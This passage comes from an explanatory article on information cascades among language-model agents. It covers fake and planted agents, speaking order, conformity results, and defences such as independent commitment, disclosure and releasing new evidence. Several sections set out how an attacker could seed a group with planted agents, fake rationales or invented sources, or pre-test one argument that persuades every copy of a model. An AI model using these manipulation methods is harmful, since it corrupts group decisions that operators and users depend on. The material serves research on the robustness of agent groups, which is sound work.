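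Xu and colleagues also told the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last, which raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well increased the stronger model's influence further but lowered the team's accuracy by about a point. The weaker agents evidently contributed something, and teams beat the stronger model working alone in both speaking orders.

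Going first isn't always an advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), agents planned a group trip, and when their preferences conflicted, the group accepted later speakers' proposals more often than those of the first speaker, who didn't yet know what the others wanted. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that speaking order shifted agents' attitudes early in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, but this effect had disappeared by the closing remarks.

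### Fake agents that always choose H

Someone who wants the group to choose H can add agents that choose it regardless of the evidence. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, analyse a line in which each agent is fake with probability e. The honest agents know e but can't tell who is fake. At q = 0.7, an H action that might be fake multiplies the odds of H by

(e + 0.7(1−e)) / (e + 0.3(1−e))

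An L action keeps its full weight because only an honest agent would choose L. The same formula, with f in place of 1−e, gave the weight of supporting rationales when only some of them were faithful.

An l signal subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds. At e = 0.30, each H action multiplies the odds by 1.55, which adds 0.44 to the log-odds. Two H actions add 0.88, so a third agent with an l signal still chooses H and a cascade begins. At e = 0.35, each H action adds only 0.39 and two add 0.78, so the third agent follows its own l signal. Above e = 0.314, a cascade on H needs three H actions in a row instead of two.

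Poojary and Berry treat the log-odds as a random walk to find how often each cascade occurs. Each H moves the log-odds up by a small step and each L moves them down by a full step, until they reach a level that starts a cascade. The table gives results from their method at q = 0.7, and its last column shows the error averaged over the two states.

| Share of fakes | Log-odds added by an H | H cascade if the state is L | H cascade if the state is H | Overall error |
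|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Just above 0 | 0.85 | 13.8% | 75.1% | 19.4% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 22.0% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 34.9% | 84.6% | 25.2% |
| 35% | 0.39 | 25.2% | 78.6% | 23.3% |

A very small share of fakes backfires on whoever planted them. Without fakes, an H followed by an L leaves the odds even. If fakes are possible, the H counts for slightly less, so the odds lean towards L. One more L then starts an L cascade, while an H cascade still needs two more H actions. If the state is L, fakes therefore reduce the chance of an H cascade until their share reaches about 2.3%. The group doesn't benefit, because correct H cascades also become rarer.

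At higher shares, adding more fakes can also make an H cascade less likely. If the state is L, the chance of an H cascade peaks at 36.5% when the share of fakes is just below the threshold of 0.314, then drops to 21.5% just above it. The chance never exceeds that peak at larger shares. It approaches about 34% as the share nears 100%, because honest agents then give almost no weight to any single H.

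*Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds a second type of fake agent that always chooses L. The two types partly offset each other. When the state is L, adding L fakes generally makes wrong cascades rarer, and the sudden drops at the thresholds shrink.

This protection depends on honest agents knowing the share of fakes. When the state is L and 30% of agents are fake but nobody suspects it, the group enters an H cascade 52% of the time instead of 35%. Each additional unsuspected fake helps the seeder. A seeder that can choose its positions needs to fill only the first two, however long the line is.

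Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning*, retells a 1995 case in which two authors secretly bought 50,000 copies of their own book from shops that the *New York Times* monitored for its bestseller list. They wanted other buyers to mistake the sales for informed demand. Krishnamurthy adds that the plan would have had little effect if people had known about it.

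### Planted opinions among people

A much smaller intervention can also have a lasting effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a single fake vote when they first appeared. One fake up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users voted those comments back up.

Early choices can steer a group even if nobody plants them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several separate online music markets in which participants could see what earlier participants had downloaded. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, popularity rankings were only weakly correlated across the markets. The language-model song experiment described earlier has a similar design.

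Neither study has correct answers to judge choices against, and neither do experiments on conventions, in which participants gain by using the same name for something. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes one such experiment, in which bots made up 15% to 35% of otherwise human groups and consistently used a new name. In a model fitted to the experiment, the tipping point was about 25%.

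The tipping point varies far more for language models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. The share also depended on which of two names the model already preferred. A share of planted agents that is harmless with one model may therefore not be harmless with another.

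### Planted opinions with reasons attached

A fake agent that can only choose H cannot discredit the evidence for L. If it can also write a rationale, it can do so, for example by claiming that the publisher has withdrawn the page an L report was based on. Honest agents may then have to discount L actions too, since some of the agents who chose L may have relied on that page.

Fake rationales can also get around the source lists described earlier, because a reader who counts each source once will give full weight to each of ten invented documents with different titles. But a rationale can expose a fake agent in a way that a bare H can't. If the agent reports a test result that others can't reproduce, they have reason to distrust everything it wrote.

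It is less clear how much reasons add to a planted answer's effect on language models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* varied what the wrong peers wrote. On broad multiple-choice questions, a single wrong peer made models abandon 11.2% of their correct answers, about half the 22.8% given earlier for unanimous peers. With four unanimous peers, the rate rose only to 24.9% when each added a one-line reason, and fell to 18.6% when they claimed to be certain.

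Sharing reasoning seems to influence other agents more than sharing only an answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate and then edited the messages each one received. With Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final-answer line shifted the recipient's preference towards the peer's answer more than twice as far as the answer alone did. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the argument, because the recipient can often infer the answer from the reasoning. It also measures influence, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether sound reasoning was more persuasive than unsound reasoning.

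In many cases the reader had apparently settled on its new answer before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer before they had written any. For 48% to 65% of the answers that changed during debate, depending on the model, the forced answer already matched the one the agent later gave. The figure was 13% to 35% for agents that changed their answers without reading peers. A reader that adopts a planted answer can therefore write a new argument for it and pass both on to later readers.

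How a system describes an agent also affects that agent's influence. Batra and colleagues told models that a peer was either a professor or a member of the public, and that it had a good or a poor record on similar questions. The stated record had more influence than the status on all three models they tested. It is reasonable for an agent to consider a peer's record if the record is true, so a system that displays records should calculate them from past answers rather than let agents describe themselves.

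In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested planted agents more directly. One agent had to answer a question after reading five peers' answers and reasons. The researchers secretly instructed some, all or none of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply when there were three, a majority. When all five peers argued for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Longer arguments for the wrong answer reduced accuracy more, as did arguments from more capable models.

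Most of the models in this study are older, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, although a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable. As in the debates described earlier, following the majority would be sensible if the peers were honest and independent, but a model reading five short messages can do little to check whether they are.

### One text that persuades every copy

Agents with the same training may also find the same false argument convincing. Suppose such an argument has a 20% chance of persuading any one agent. If five agents react independently, it persuades a majority only 5.8% of the time. If they are copies that react identically, it persuades all five 20% of the time. Someone with access to the same model could also test arguments on it in advance and use one that works, which would raise the odds well above 20%.

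There is some evidence that similar training makes models more persuasive to one another. In several of the tasks that Ko and colleagues used, planted agents running on Qwen2.5 14B reduced the accuracy of a Qwen reader more than those running on GPT-4o did. The researchers suggest that models from one family find each other's style or content more convincing. The experiment compares only a few models and doesn't test that explanation. It also doesn't measure whether one fixed text persuades many copies at once, which matters more for a large group.

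### Answering before reading others

The simplest protection is for agents to commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, which removes the advantage of going first. When agents answer in turn, two fake agents who go first and choose H make everyone after them choose H too, if nobody suspects them. If eleven agents instead vote at the same time and two are fake, the majority is still right 73% of the time when the state is L, compared with 92% if all eleven are honest.

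Committing leads to more mistakes among the early agents if their first answers are final. At q = 0.7, the first eleven agents in an ordinary line are right more than 70% of the time on average because the later ones can follow the earlier ones. If all eleven rely on their own signals, they make about 1.1 more mistakes between them. Each later agent can then follow the majority of those eleven and errs less than 8% of the time, instead of 15.5%. After about fifteen more agents, the policy has prevented as many mistakes as it caused. If agents can revise their answers after everyone has committed, the only drawbacks are the extra computation and the delay.

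Keeping agents apart also preserves disagreement, which can warn that an answer is wrong. Batra and colleagues compared debate with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When groups that initially split two to one became unanimous, they adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

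Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the three models, and the difference for the third could have been chance. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found no such benefit. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B were right 66.7% of the time when they corrected their own work in isolation and 60.7% after debate.

Copies of a model still share errors when they answer separately. Batra and colleagues ran a longer test on questions where the copies had first disagreed. Three copies were worth 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters after twelve rounds of working alone, and 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. Even the higher figures overstate the copies' independence, because the test left out every question on which all three began with the same mistake.

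Another option is to let agents read one another but tell them to resist pressure. The study of 23 models tested several such prompts against both wrong and right peers. The best published method raised the rate at which models kept correct answers when peers were wrong by 7.9 points, but lowered the rate at which they accepted corrections when peers were right by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the question before answering raised both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer themselves. On factual recall and hard science questions, it had the same drawback as the other methods.

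An honest dissenter protects AI agents from conformity less than it protects people. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, a single ally cut the rate at which people adopted a group's wrong answer from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found no average effect when one of seven peers gave the right answer, with conformity at 13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one. In the 23-model study, which used groups of four, one correct peer reduced conformity by 7.5 points on broad multiple-choice questions. Group size may explain part of the difference, since one voice is a larger share of four than of seven.

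### Disclosing evidence instead of following

Early agents can also protect those who come later by revealing their signals even after they would prefer to follow the group. Krishnamurthy studies agents that care about the whole group's result. Each agent either reveals its observation or copies the previous agent, and copying ends the group's learning. The penalty for copying is larger when the public belief is more uncertain. Under his assumptions, the best policy is to reveal observations until the public belief crosses a boundary, and then to copy.

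In the binary model, this amounts to choosing how large a lead one kind of signal needs before agents stop disclosing.

| Lead at which disclosure stops | Average number of agents that disclose | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 1.4% |

The first row shows the ordinary cascade, in which agents reveal their signals only while it suits them. An average of six more disclosures reduces the error from 15.5% to 3.3%.

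When agents can communicate only through their actions, disclosing a contrary signal means choosing the option they think is probably wrong. Language-model agents can choose H and still write that their own evidence favoured L. The remaining drawback is that disclosure reveals agents' private observations, which Jain and Krishnamurthy weigh against improving the group's estimate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for language-model agents again has a threshold, whether a central operator controls the agents or has to pay them to disclose. Their algorithm learns an approximate threshold from experience, so the operator doesn't need to know how precise the agents' signals are.

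Disclosure works only if agents are honest and their signals are independent. If four agents read the same page and each discloses it as a signal for H, the group counts a lead of four when it has only one signal. It then stops with a 30% chance of error, not the 3.3% that four independent signals would give. Source lists would reveal the shared page, but not a bias the agents share from training.

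### Releasing new evidence

A cascade in the standard model is fragile because it rests on only slightly more evidence than one agent has. If a group is in an H cascade with a lead of two and someone publishes one new l signal of precision 0.7, the lead drops to one. The next agent with an l signal then has evenly balanced evidence and follows its own signal, so actions become informative again.

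Publishing one new signal after a cascade has begun overturns a wrong cascade 41% of the time and a correct one 1.4% of the time, reducing the group's overall error from 15.5% to 10.3%. Publishing the same signal before the first agent moves doesn't help the group, because it only takes the place of the first agent's action. If the signal is slightly more precise than the agents' own, publishing it early does harm, as with the public AI label described earlier. An operator with limited evidence should therefore hold some back until the agents have begun to agree.

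Doubt about whether the old evidence still applies can have the same effect as new evidence. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 10% chance that the state is redrawn at random after a hundred agents have acted, and therefore a 5% chance that it changes. The next agent returns to following its own signal even if nothing has changed. The group eventually switches its choice more than 9% of the time, so many of the switches are unnecessary.

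Because cascades are fragile, a planted report that readers mistake for a genuine signal can also reopen a question the group had answered correctly.

Groups that count the same reports several times are not fragile in this way. In the earlier example of naive agents, the sixth would have needed 17 contrary signals to return to even odds. Language models may have a similar problem. Batra and colleagues studied groups that all began with a disagreement. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous, and few agents were still changing their answers. The experiment introduced no new evidence, so it doesn't show how much would have changed the agents' answers.

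If agents' signals are correlated, the published evidence has to come from outside what they share. Running a test provides such evidence, because the result doesn't depend on what the agents learned in training.
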